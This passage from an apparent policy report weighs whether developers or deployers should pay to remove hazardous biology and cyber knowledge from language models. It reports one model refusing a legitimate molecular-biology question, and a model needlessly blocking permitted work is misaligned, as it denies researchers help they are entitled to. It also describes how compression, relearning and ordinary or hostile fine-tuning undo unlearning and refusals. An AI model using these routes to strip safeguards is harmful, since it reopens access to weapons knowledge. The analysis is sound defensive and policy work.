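| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

The rebound here was at most 5 percentage points, and it was largest in a model that unlearning had already badly damaged. In another model, Qwen-3-8B, it reached 13 points for one method on the cybersecurity questions. Sadhu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83%. Compression can therefore undo some unlearning, but how much depends heavily on the method and on what the model was supposed to forget.

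MANSU first finds the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers, about 3% of the weights, and then changes only those parts, avoiding the weights that matter most for ordinary text. Finally, it enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. On this model, compression made the forgetting slightly stronger, but the model still scored 39%, well above chance. On Qwen-3-8B, the score after MANSU was 58%. Surviving compression does not show that the forgetting would survive fine-tuning.

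Yuan and Yuan traced much of the problem to rounding during unlearning in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (December 2026). Common unlearning programs store the weights in a 16-bit format while changing them, and round to the nearest permitted value after every step. Most updates are too small to survive this rounding, so 83% to 95% of the weights never change in two widely used programs. The changes that survive are mostly in weights close to zero, where 4-bit rounding easily erases them.

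Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding. Their version rounds up or down at random, with odds that let small changes add up over time. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained to forget news articles, the score for word-for-word recall after compression fell from 30.2 to 0.09. When they stopped unlearning earlier to avoid overdoing it, the new rounding still removed about 92% of the rebound. The fix costs almost nothing, although a developer may have to adjust other settings so the model doesn't forget too much. It may matter less for hazardous knowledge, because the program they checked for WMDP left unchanged at most 22% of the weights it trained.

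A deployer that compresses a model may not know that this weakens a safeguard. The developer can test a 4-bit copy before release and choose an unlearning method that still works after compression. *KUDA* (2026), for example, reports no evident recovery of the removed knowledge after compression for another unlearning method.

### Making relearning harder

Unlearning usually leaves a model able to learn the subject again. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced gradient sealing, which is meant to block the learning itself. It acts on gates, the parts of a network that control how much of a signal passes through. When the input to a gate is strongly negative, the gate is almost shut, and the corrections that fine-tuning sends back through it shrink to almost nothing.

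The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on sample hazardous text and records which gates open further as the copy learns. The developer then trains the original model to keep those gates nearly shut on hazardous text. The same training suppresses hazardous answers and preserves ordinary ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the WMDP questions, compared with 65.4% for a model with no defence. A model treated with RMU did almost as well as the sealed model, scoring 34.8%. In cybersecurity, the sealed model scored 30.2%, the best competing defence 31.1% and the undefended model 43.8%. Since RMU has failed in other recovery tests, 125 steps may be too few to separate a durable defence from a weak one. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 10,000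 steps in their tests.

Sealing had mixed results on invented facts about fictional authors, which the models had never seen. It helped several smaller models, but did almost nothing for the largest, with 9 billion parameters, when the attacker's facts differed from those the developer had used. On a 100-point measure of how many facts a model reveals, fine-tuning brought the sealed model to 92.9 and the undefended model to 90.9. When the attacker and developer used the same facts, the sealed model reached only 45.1. A developer cannot count on such a match, because it does not know what text an attacker will choose.

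### Results on larger models

The best evidence that unlearning can last without much loss of general ability comes from Sondej and colleagues. Their method, RepSelect, damps the strong directions that hazardous and ordinary text share, so that unlearning mostly changes the weaker, more specific ones. They tested it on three models and five subjects, including hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In all 15 combinations, the reduction that remained after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original.

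The multiples are so large partly because some of the older methods hardly reduced the hazardous knowledge before they had to stop. Every method was stopped once it had changed the model's ordinary predictions by a small fixed amount. RepSelect's own scores are still impressive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of a correct biology answer was 1.7% after unlearning and 3.3% after fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning made ten passes over only 282 short texts, far less text than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

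Proud and Fram (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, published in November. They work at Reflection AI and wanted a method the company could apply after finding a dangerous capability. They tested several methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl. No method they tested was both selective and durable.

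Changing a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model removed much of its skill at Perl without excessive damage in all five runs. After training on just eight examples, all five models regained at least half of the skill they had lost. Changing every layer was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model could solve dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, so a developer would have little chance to stop at the right moment. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning alone cannot justify releasing an open model.

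The two papers' results may differ partly because the researchers tried to remove different things. Perl has a lot in common with Python and other languages that the model was supposed to keep, while Sondej and colleagues mostly removed separate facts and unwanted habits. Making a weapon takes both facts and skills, so success at removing facts would not be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that methods applied after training have fundamental limits. Intervening during training looks more effective so far. In *DETER*, when active suppression was added to filtering, a 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to learn medicine.

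### One repair or many

Any firm that holds the weights can run a cheap unlearning method, but it makes little sense for a thousand firms to each do so. Suppose a repair costs *R* and each of *n* deployers spends *c* on installing and checking the repaired model. The total is *R* + *nc* if the developer makes the repair and *n*(*R* + *c*) if every deployer makes its own, which is (*n* − 1)*R* more.

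The chips for a cheap method cost so little that *R* is mostly staff time for choosing examples, adjusting settings and testing the result. If *R* were $10,000 (an assumed figure), a thousand deployers would spend $10 million on work the developer could do once for $10,000. Each deployer would also need a collection of hazardous text, and Sondej and colleagues warn that assembling such collections carries its own risk of misuse.

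It is impractical for each deployer to use the durable method separately, because hardly any could pay $120 million to clean up a model they did not train. A deployer that tried would also use more than a third of the original training compute, the threshold at which EU guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model. Deployers usually lack the original training data as well. Lee and colleagues had much the same problem with Gemma, and their inexpensive repair made the model noticeably worse at everything else.

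How easily a repair spreads depends on how deployers get the model. If they use it through the developer's servers, the developer replaces the model once, and the retailer with the chatbot gets the new version automatically. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a repaired version, but each deployer has to switch to it, and the old copies remain in circulation. Unlike filtering, unlearning leaves the developer with the original model, which it can offer to approved users such as the vaccine laboratory without paying for a second training run.

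A modifier may lose the benefit of the developer's unlearning as soon as it fine-tunes the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, and recovery rates above 88% when someone tries to undo it deliberately. The modifier would therefore have to test its own copy after each round of fine-tuning, even if the developer had paid for the original unlearning. If the knowledge had returned, the modifier could run a cheap unlearning method again, but this would probably only suppress the knowledge, and the next round of fine-tuning could bring it back.

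## How firms adapt models, and what they can control

A deployer can usefully share the work of removal only where it controls a source of risk, meaning that it has the power to change that source. A firm can control some sources and not others. For example, a hospital can choose every document it gives its model but be unable to change the model's weights. The table shows who controls six sources of risk, depending on how the deployer gets the model.

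| Source of risk | Deployer uses the developer's servers | Deployer runs its own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer |
| Weights | Developer | Deployer, for its own copy |
| Documents given to the model | Deployer, and users who paste in text | Deployer, and users who paste in text |
| Tools | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer |
| User access | Developer decides which firms get accounts, deployer decides which people can use the product | Deployer |
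| Monitoring | Both | Deployer |

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor traffic from all its customers and notice someone who spreads suspicious questions across several of their products. The deployer can monitor its own users, knowing who they are and what they normally ask.

Sometimes another company sits between the model's developer and its deployer. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. In these chains, the intermediary may hold the accounts and logs, and the developer may not know the final deployer's identity.

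A deployer can also switch to a different model. This reduces its own exposure, but the old model stays the same for everyone else who uses it.

### What each kind of adaptation can change

The simplest way to adapt a model is with a prompt, here meaning standing instructions that the firm sends with every question. The retailer can instruct its chatbot to discuss only orders and returns. This narrows what customers normally get, but it doesn't change the weights. At best, it suppresses hazardous knowledge, and a customer who finds the right wording may still get an answer about viruses.

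Retrieval adds documents to what the model reads. The firm decides which documents go into the collection and which users can get answers from them. It can leave out a hazardous paper, but retrieval can't remove anything the model learned in training.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search or a query to a stock database. They determine where the model's information comes from and what it can do with it. A chatbot with open web search might fetch a virology paper, but one that can only look up orders never will.

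A firm can do all of this through the developer's servers, but none of it removes anything from the weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update their models under unchanged names, so the firm may not even know which weights it is using. A safety test the retailer ran last month may therefore no longer apply.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A firm with its own copy can use it to attempt unlearning, to teach the model new material or, deliberately or not, to bring back what the developer suppressed. Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which they share control with the customer, who supplies the examples while the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer can screen the examples, as OpenAI does for GPT-4o, but *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation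 Consistency* (2025) notes that harmless examples can also weaken safeguards, so an attacker could use them to get past the screening. It also cites an experiment in which 340 hostile examples were enough to remove the safeguards of the earlier GPT-4.

A firm can merge two or more related models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. The merged model can inherit knowledge and weaknesses from each model it was made from, so the firm has to know something about all of them. A firm can also use merging to improve safety, by blending some of the original model's weights back into a fine-tuned copy to recover refusals lost in fine-tuning.

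### How common each kind is

Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, probably account for most usage of foundation models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cite an estimate of 80%. Supply is also concentrated. Among the 1,204 companies that Cen and colleagues link through the supply of models, the top 10% hold 84.6% of the relationships. That figure counts all relationships equally, and Cen and colleagues expect weighting by revenue to show even more concentration.

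For open models, the best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and had annotators record how developers had made the most popular models. Of the 2025 downloads in that popular group:

- 12.2% were of compressed models, up from 3.8% in 2024.
- 8.8% were of models that someone had fine-tuned with a cheap method that trains only a small part of the weights, up from 6.5%.
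- 1.3% were of merged models, down from 1.4%.

The growth in compression matters because compression can partly reverse unlearning. Intermediaries do much of the compression. Three online groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A hospital that downloads a compressed copy from such a group may get a model with weaker safeguards than the original, although neither the hospital nor the developer changed the model.

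In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 recorded links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. Merges were much rarer. By their counts, about a fifth of the fine-tuned models descend from a model that was itself fine-tuned, and some family trees run to nearly 40 generations. One IBM model shows the usual pattern on a small scale. It had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and the rest compressed, and its family grew to 147 models over five generations.

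Less information is available further along these chains. Laufer and colleagues found that a model's documentation is on average about twice as long as that of its descendants, and that about 30% of derived models carry text marked as automatically generated. Licences change in about 15% of cases, usually towards looser terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. When a derived model has a different licence, that licence most often has no such conditions. Someone modifying a model several steps down the chain may therefore not know which safeguards the original had or which uses its developer prohibited.

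Neither study can show how many businesses adapt models in each way. An upload may come from a student, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to publish it. Prompting and retrieval don't produce a new model, so they don't appear in these counts, even though any firm with access to a server can do both.

### When the model reads what it never learned

Data filtering does not stop a model from using information it retrieves. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on risky biology and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each one. Their models answered the questions both "closed-book", using only their own knowledge, and "open-book", when they were also given the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models performed well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one.

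O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made the test easy, asking for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after reading the abstract. The result therefore shows that a filtered model can still read and report hazardous material, but not that it could combine dozens of papers into a working plan as well as a model trained on the subject.

They also point out that the model adds little if an attacker could easily find the hazardous text by searching. The danger is greater when a deployer's collection holds material that outsiders could not easily get or understand. For a hospital or laboratory, this might include unpublished results, internal protocols or paywalled papers.

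Developers have one partial defence in circuit breaking, a form of suppression that scrambles the model's internal activity when it handles harmful text. Models treated this way did badly on the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstract, all their defences failed, including the combined one.

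Retrieval is therefore mainly the deployer's risk to manage, since the deployer chooses the collection and decides who can query it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that runs its own servers could train a single filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking. Approved researchers would get much of what they need without the developer having to train a second model. This works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who has downloaded the model can connect it to any library.

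### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model, even for harmless purposes, can weaken its developer's safeguards, mostly refusals and other forms of suppression. If the developer kept hazardous knowledge out during training, there is none for ordinary fine-tuning to restore.

In *SafeTune*, the broadest recent study, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless text and measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaging over seven tests. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and text, the model refused less often afterwards. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. The effect of training on code ranged from almost nothing in one model to a drop from 78.1% to 13.6% in another. Knowing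 what a firm fine-tuned on is therefore not enough to predict the damage. They ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little.

In a case study resembling a project a hospital might try, researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but its refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. A hospital that checked only the medical answers would have missed the drop in refusals.

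Seth and colleagues partly repaired the model by merging some of the original model's weights back in, which took 4.3 seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0% without lowering the exam score. A different patch, applied at full strength, left the model with a refusal rate of 13.5% and an exam score of 20.7%. The repair takes very little computation, but someone with enough skill has to choose the settings and test the result.

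Damage can also appear in a language that the firm never tests. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples, split equally between English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then judged the model's answers to harmful requests. In Korean, the share it flagged as unsafe or doubtful rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, but they detected no change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they left Korean out of the training, and the share also rose in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which the training never included.

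The harm was real, but a firm that relied on the classifier's automatic score would have considerably overestimated it. Nikkumbh and colleagues had three native speakers read Korean answers without knowing which model had produced them. For one version of the fine-tuned model, the readers found increases of 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 14 by the classifier's count.

A modifier can prevent some of this damage during fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 of the original model's refusals and tested two ways of using them. One method used them to adjust each training update so that it interfered less with refusing, which cut the Korean increase by about two thirds. Adding five copies of each refusal to the training data worked better, but the model then refused more harmless requests. Both methods have to run during fine-tuning, so only whoever does the fine-tuning can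 use them.

Results from studies of published models are less consistent. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. One medical model, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to risky medical questions 61.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original. Another medical version of the same original did so only 4.8% of the time. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that two medical models scored lower than their originals, and that the larger model's score fell more.

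*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that some medical models became less safe and others safer. UltraMedical was among those that consistently improved, the reverse of its result on the medical questions. The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can lower or raise measured safety, depending on the benchmark and on who or what judges the answers. Fine-tuning for a narrow task, such as answering only yes or no, can also leave a model unable to write coherent answers, which makes ordinary safety scores hard to interpret.

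All this evidence comes from laboratory experiments or from models that researchers picked, so it cannot show what share of deployed models have lost safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined fine-tuned models that organisations could download and reuse, but deliberately included some built to be unsafe. Still, the damage occurred often enough, and was hard enough to predict, that anyone who modifies a model would be careless not to check for it. These studies also mostly measure whether a model answers or refuses. A model that stops refusing usefully helps an attacker only if it has the hazardous knowledge or can look it up.

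### The retailer, the hospital and the laboratory

In the retailer's case, the developer does almost all the work on hazardous knowledge, from filtering the training data to monitoring traffic on its own servers. The retailer can limit the chatbot to orders and returns, give it no web search, and report customers who keep asking about pathogens. These steps cost little and would not make the chatbot less useful to the retailer's customers.

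Managing the document collection is a large task that the hospital must do itself, because the developer does not know what the hospital has on file or which doctors need it. The hospital can leave out papers that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, or let only certain staff query them, and it can record who asked what. If the hospital uses the developer's servers, each passage the software retrieves goes to the developer along with the question, so the developer's filters can provide a second check. If the hospital runs its own copy of the model, there is no second check unless it installs one.

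The laboratory has the most control. Once it downloads the weights, it alone decides what to fine-tune on, who may use the result and how to secure the machine that holds it. Only the laboratory can test the fine-tuned copy, since the developer may never learn that the copy exists. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that downstream developers retest safety after any fine-tuning, however minor it seems, and document their changes. For the laboratory, that means testing refusals in every language its staff use and checking whether any suppressed knowledge has returned.

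The laboratory still needs the developer to tell it which knowledge was removed, which was only suppressed and how to test for each, because it can't work these out reliably from the weights. The developer can publish that information once for everyone who modifies the model. It could also give the laboratory supervised access to a filtered model with a library of virology papers, and then the laboratory might not need to put the knowledge back into the weights.

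## The argument that the cheapest avoider should pay

A developer and a deployer can often reduce the same risk at very different costs. Economists who study accident law generally argue that in such cases the cost should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which they call the least-cost avoider.

### The principle and its limits

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, look for legal rules that minimize the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. For accidents and pollution, this suggests putting the cost on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, they would put the cost on the party that can most easily correct a wrong choice by inducing the cheapest avoider to act.

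Uncertainty therefore counts somewhat in favour of charging the developer. If a law wrongly charged the deployers, thousands of them would have to find one another and agree to pay the developer to filter its data. A wrongly charged developer could change its existing contracts with customers who use its servers, though it would have much less influence over firms that had downloaded its weights.

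Sometimes both parties should act. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example with drivers and cyclists in which an accident causes a loss of 100. The table uses his numbers but replaces the driver with a developer and the cyclist with a deployer.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
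| Deployer only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Developer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The total cost is lowest when both firms take care. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the deployer would have no reason to spend its 2, and the total would be 13. The total would be 14 if the deployer had to pay for them all. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, can give both a reason to take care. The developer spends 3 to avoid an expected liability of 12, and the deployer spends 2 to avoid one of 10.

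In Shavell's version, the cyclists are also the victims, so they have their own reason to be careful. The victims of a weapon are neither the developer nor the deployer, and under the negligence rule these victims would bear the remaining expected loss of 6 without being able to reduce it.

In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) distinguish joint care, where each party's effort makes the other's more useful, from alternative care, where it makes the other's less useful. The least-cost avoider rule applies to the extreme case of alternative care, in which only one party should act. One of their examples is a person drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank, where only one bystander needs to jump in.

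For hazardous knowledge in the weights, one party's precautions largely replace the other's. Once the developer has filtered the training data well, a deployer gains little by also trying unlearning. The hospital's control over its documents is closer to joint care, where both parties need to act. Locking up a virology paper achieves little if the model learned the same material in training, but much more if it did not. We can therefore use the rule to decide who should clean the weights, but not to excuse the other party from all other precautions.

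### Why firms cannot simply bargain

Which firm the law holds liable would matter less if the firms could bargain with each other. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagines a rancher whose cattle eat a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, and keeping the steer means turning that money down. As long as bargaining is free, the rancher makes the same decision either way, and the law affects only how wealth is divided between the two.

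By this reasoning, a law that charged deployers would lead them to pay the developer to filter. But Coase considered costless bargaining very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, writes that Coase never meant to offer the theorem now named after him, and that he used negotiated solutions largely as a convenient fiction to expose the errors of an earlier theory.

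A few large customers might well be able to negotiate with a developer. Thousands of small ones would struggle, because each would benefit from a filtered model whether or not it had helped pay for the filtering. They also could not inspect the training data to check that the developer had removed the hazardous material.

The people a weapon might hurt cannot bargain at all, because nobody knows who they are before the attack and there may be millions of them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains that customers who know how risky each restaurant is will avoid the dangerous ones, so restaurants have a reason to be careful even without liability. Strangers have no such influence, because they buy nothing from the firm that endangers them. Coase himself suggested that direct government regulation might be the answer when smoke harms a vast number of people.

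### The case for the developer

The argument for charging the developer has five premises:

1. Removing the knowledge prevents more harm than it costs.
2. The developer can remove it more cheaply than deployers can.
3. One removal by the developer protects every deployment.
4. If the law charged someone else, bargaining would not move the work to the developer.
5. People with a legitimate need for the knowledge can get it some other way, or they lose less than everyone else gains.

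Nobody has measured how much harm removal prevents, but we can calculate how much it would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage. By the earlier estimate, filtering the data for a $200 million model would take about $420,000 of computing, which pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than about 1 in 24,000. A durable repair after training would cost $120 million or more, so it would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 83.

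The calculation that makes the break-even point for filtering look easy to reach leaves out labels, testing, lost science and the attacker's other options. If a rival's unfiltered model is nearly as good, an attacker can switch to it, and filtering a single model may prevent almost nothing. The first premise is therefore much more convincing for a rule that covers all the leading developers than for one company acting alone.

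The evidence that the developer is cheaper is stronger. Let *C* be the compute used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues spent an estimated 0.83% of *C* on filtering. Lee and colleagues needed at least 60% of *C* to repair a finished model by distillation after unlearning and make it as durable as one trained on filtered data. If one deployer paid for such a repair, the ratio would be:

0.60*C* ÷ 0.0083*C* ≈ 72

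If *n* deployers each repaired their own copies, their combined bill would be about 72*n* times the developer's, or 72,000 times with a thousand deployers.

These figures come from different experiments, so 72 is only a rough guide. O'Brien and colleagues studied biology in much larger models than Lee and colleagues, who studied Korean and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues compared their repaired models with models of the same design trained from scratch on filtered data, but their data came already sorted by subject, so the comparison left out the cost of running a filter.

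The ratio also depends on how the costs are counted. Filtering took 18% as many chip-hours as training, which would lower the ratio to about 3. For the $200 million model, the ratio of $120 million to $420,000 is about 286. The developer is the cheaper avoider on every count, but how much cheaper is uncertain.

Multiplying by *n* is more questionable, because a thousand deployers would never each pay for a repair on that scale. They would use a cheap method that only suppressed the knowledge, switch to another model or do nothing. The large total is better read as a reason durable removal will not happen if the law leaves it to deployers.

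A single removal protects every deployment against hazardous knowledge in the weights, but gives much less protection when a deployer supplies hazardous documents or somebody deliberately fine-tunes the model on them. The third premise therefore supports charging the developer for removal from the original model, but not for dealing with everything that later happens to each copy.

### How timing changes the answer

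The developer's advantage is largest before training and shrinks sharply afterward. The table compares the compute needed for durable removal, as a share of the original training compute.

| When the developer acts | Developer acts once | *n* deployers each repair a copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.83% | at least 60% × *n* | about 72*n* |
| After training | at least 60% | at least 60% × *n* | *n* |

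After training, the developer's main advantage is that it can repair the model once for every deployer. It may also have the original data and more skilled staff, but it has no special technique that makes a single repair cheaper. Being able to do the work once is still a very good reason to ask the developer to do it when there are a thousand deployers, but if the only deployer is a bank that commissioned a private model, compute gives little reason to prefer either of them.

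By this argument, a modifier that puts the knowledge back should pay instead of the developer. If the vaccine laboratory fine-tunes its copy on hazardous papers, only the laboratory has the modified copy, and it could have avoided the problem by choosing different papers or securing the machine. A new version from the developer would not change the laboratory's weights.

A court that judges a case only after an attack could easily misjudge when the harm should have been prevented. The doctrine of last clear chance assigns responsibility to whoever had the last chance to prevent the accident. That would usually be the deployer, even if the developer could have prevented the problem years earlier at 1/72 of the cost. But it would be unfair to judge the developer by what everyone learned later, because before training it may not know which subjects will prove dangerous or how many firms will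 use the model.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also point out that if neither party knows what care would cost the other, neither can predict which of them a court will call the cheapest avoider. When one party takes care, it also reduces the other's expected liability, so each has a reason to wait for the other to act. They call the result a tragedy of common safety, in which both parties take too little care.

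This is probably a minor problem before training, because the developer is clearly the cheaper party. It is more serious afterwards, when the two firms' costs are closer and each may not know what the other has done. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines for failing to take care, which apply whether or not an accident happens. They also propose letting a party that takes care recover its cost, since both parties benefit. However, they assume an ideal regulator, and acknowledge that a real one may fall under the influence of the firms it oversees.

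### The case for the deployer

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is spread along the supply chain. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how others will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, but they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. The firm at the end of the chain knows the most about how it uses the system, but may not know about faults further up.

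The paper covers agents in fields such as finance and online content, and doesn't specifically discuss weapons. Microsoft, which sells AI services to other firms, funded the work. Still, the point about knowledge applies here. A developer can't tell whether a question about viral growth comes from a vaccine researcher or from someone who has stolen that researcher's password, but the researcher's laboratory has a better chance of finding out.

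The four main reasons to charge the deployer are that it knows what the model is used for, earns money from that use, can block dangerous people, and may be using the model for something harmless. Each has some merit, but they support different duties.

Knowing how a model will be used helps a firm choose which documents and tools to give it. It helps much less in controlling the knowledge in the weights, which is the same in every copy and may come out in ways the firm never intended. The retailer knows that its chatbot is for returns and deliveries, but an attacker can try to use it for something else.

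A deployer should perhaps pay part of the cost because it earns money from its use of the model, but the developer may earn money from every deployment. Revenue alone therefore supports sharing the cost, but it does not show who should remove the hazardous knowledge.

The best of the four arguments is that deployers can block dangerous people. A deployer that knows its staff or customers can check identities and close accounts more cheaply than a developer can. But an attacker needs to find only one careless firm. Suppose each deployer has a 1% chance of letting an attacker through, and their failures are independent. Someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real failures are not independent, and developers may notice repeated attempts, but relying on many deployers to block attackers separately is still risky if all their models contain the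 same hazardous knowledge.

Finally, the retailer only wants a chatbot, so it could reasonably object to paying for protection against bioweapons. But a filtered model is almost as useful to the retailer, which never needed the virology. The more deployers are like the retailer, the stronger the case for a default model without the hazardous knowledge and an exception for the few deployers that need it.

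Reed and colleagues conclude that charging any one party for everything would hold it responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but assign duties to others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For hazardous knowledge, under these criteria, the developer pays to clean the original weights, the deployer pays to manage documents, tools and users, and a modifier pays for its own changes. This division also fits Shavell's example, where the total cost is lowest if both parties take care.

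### When the laboratory needs the knowledge

The hardest objection to removal is that the vaccine laboratory needs some of the same virology that could help an attacker. Removing that knowledge for everyone puts part of the burden of protecting the public on the laboratory. Patients are also harmed if its vaccine arrives later or not at all. The 0.83% figure doesn't include these harms.

A small test in September 2026 illustrates the frustration that restrictions can cause. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the researcher's blog bede.im, reports that the molecular biologist Joshua Quick wrote a question about using saponin, a compound that breaks open human cells, to prepare clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its answer at 75%. Four leading open models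 also answered, and the best answers from two of them scored 85%. One of those two answers cost five cents and took less than four minutes.

This was one question with one judge, and the refusal came from safeguards around the model, so it is weak evidence of what removal would do. But it shows that a restriction can block useful work without making the information hard to get. If researchers respond by moving to unrestricted models, the developer also can't monitor their use.

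If the developer owes damages for an attack but earns only modest fees from a few hundred virologists, it will tend to restrict too much, because it bears part of the harm from being too permissive while patients and laboratories bear most of the harm from being too strict. Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting a cost on whoever is best placed to compare it with the benefits. Nobody is well placed to do that here, because the developer knows what filtering costs and the laboratory knows what the missing virology is worth.

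Offering separate versions avoids having to make one choice for everyone. Let *L* be the loss to legitimate users if the developer removes the knowledge for all. Let *M* be the cost of making and running a second version, *V* the cost of vetting its users, and *E* the expected harm from approved users who misuse it or let it leak. Separate versions are better than removal for all when:

*L* > *M* + *V* + *E*

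If the developer trains the second version from scratch, *M* is roughly the price of another training run, which fees from a few laboratories are unlikely to cover. Roland and colleagues make *M* much smaller by training one model with modules that the developer can switch off, but they warn that a production system would need significant engineering work. A developer that made its public version by unlearning already has the full model, so *M* is mainly the cost of running it securely.

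Cheaper versions do not solve the problem of overlap. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap heavily. Leaving a virology module off can keep virology away from the retailer, but the laboratory that switches it on gets knowledge useful for weapons along with knowledge useful for vaccines. Safety then depends on the vetting and on the laboratory's own security, so *V* and *E* matter more than *M*.

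Access should also be no wider than the work requires. This is the security principle of least privilege, to which Roland and colleagues link their approach. A laboratory working on flu vaccines might need the virology module but not the cybersecurity one.

### Who should pay for vetting

OpenAI already gives some vetted users access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme to expand access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparation. In October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a plan under which eligible academic laboratories can apply for sponsored access. Later that month, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* listed trust-based access and specific biological and chemical safeguards among the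 protections for a newer version.

These programmes make a separate route for scientists much more practical than it sounded a few years ago. They control who can reach a model, but they don't remove knowledge from the one everybody else uses. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to filter the default model and vet people for access to the other model.

If each applicant had to pay for its own checks, a drug company would hardly notice, but a small university laboratory might give up. The fee would then favor wealthy applicants, and wealth is a poor guide to either safety or scientific value. If the developer pays, it can spread the cost across its customers, including retailers that gain nothing from the virology but benefit as members of the public.

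The least-cost avoider principle is a reason to divide the checks. A university already knows whom it employs and what they work on, so it can confirm this at little expense. The developer can monitor use of the model because it has the logs. Neither is well placed to check that institutions in every country are what they claim to be, and a government or an international body might do that better.

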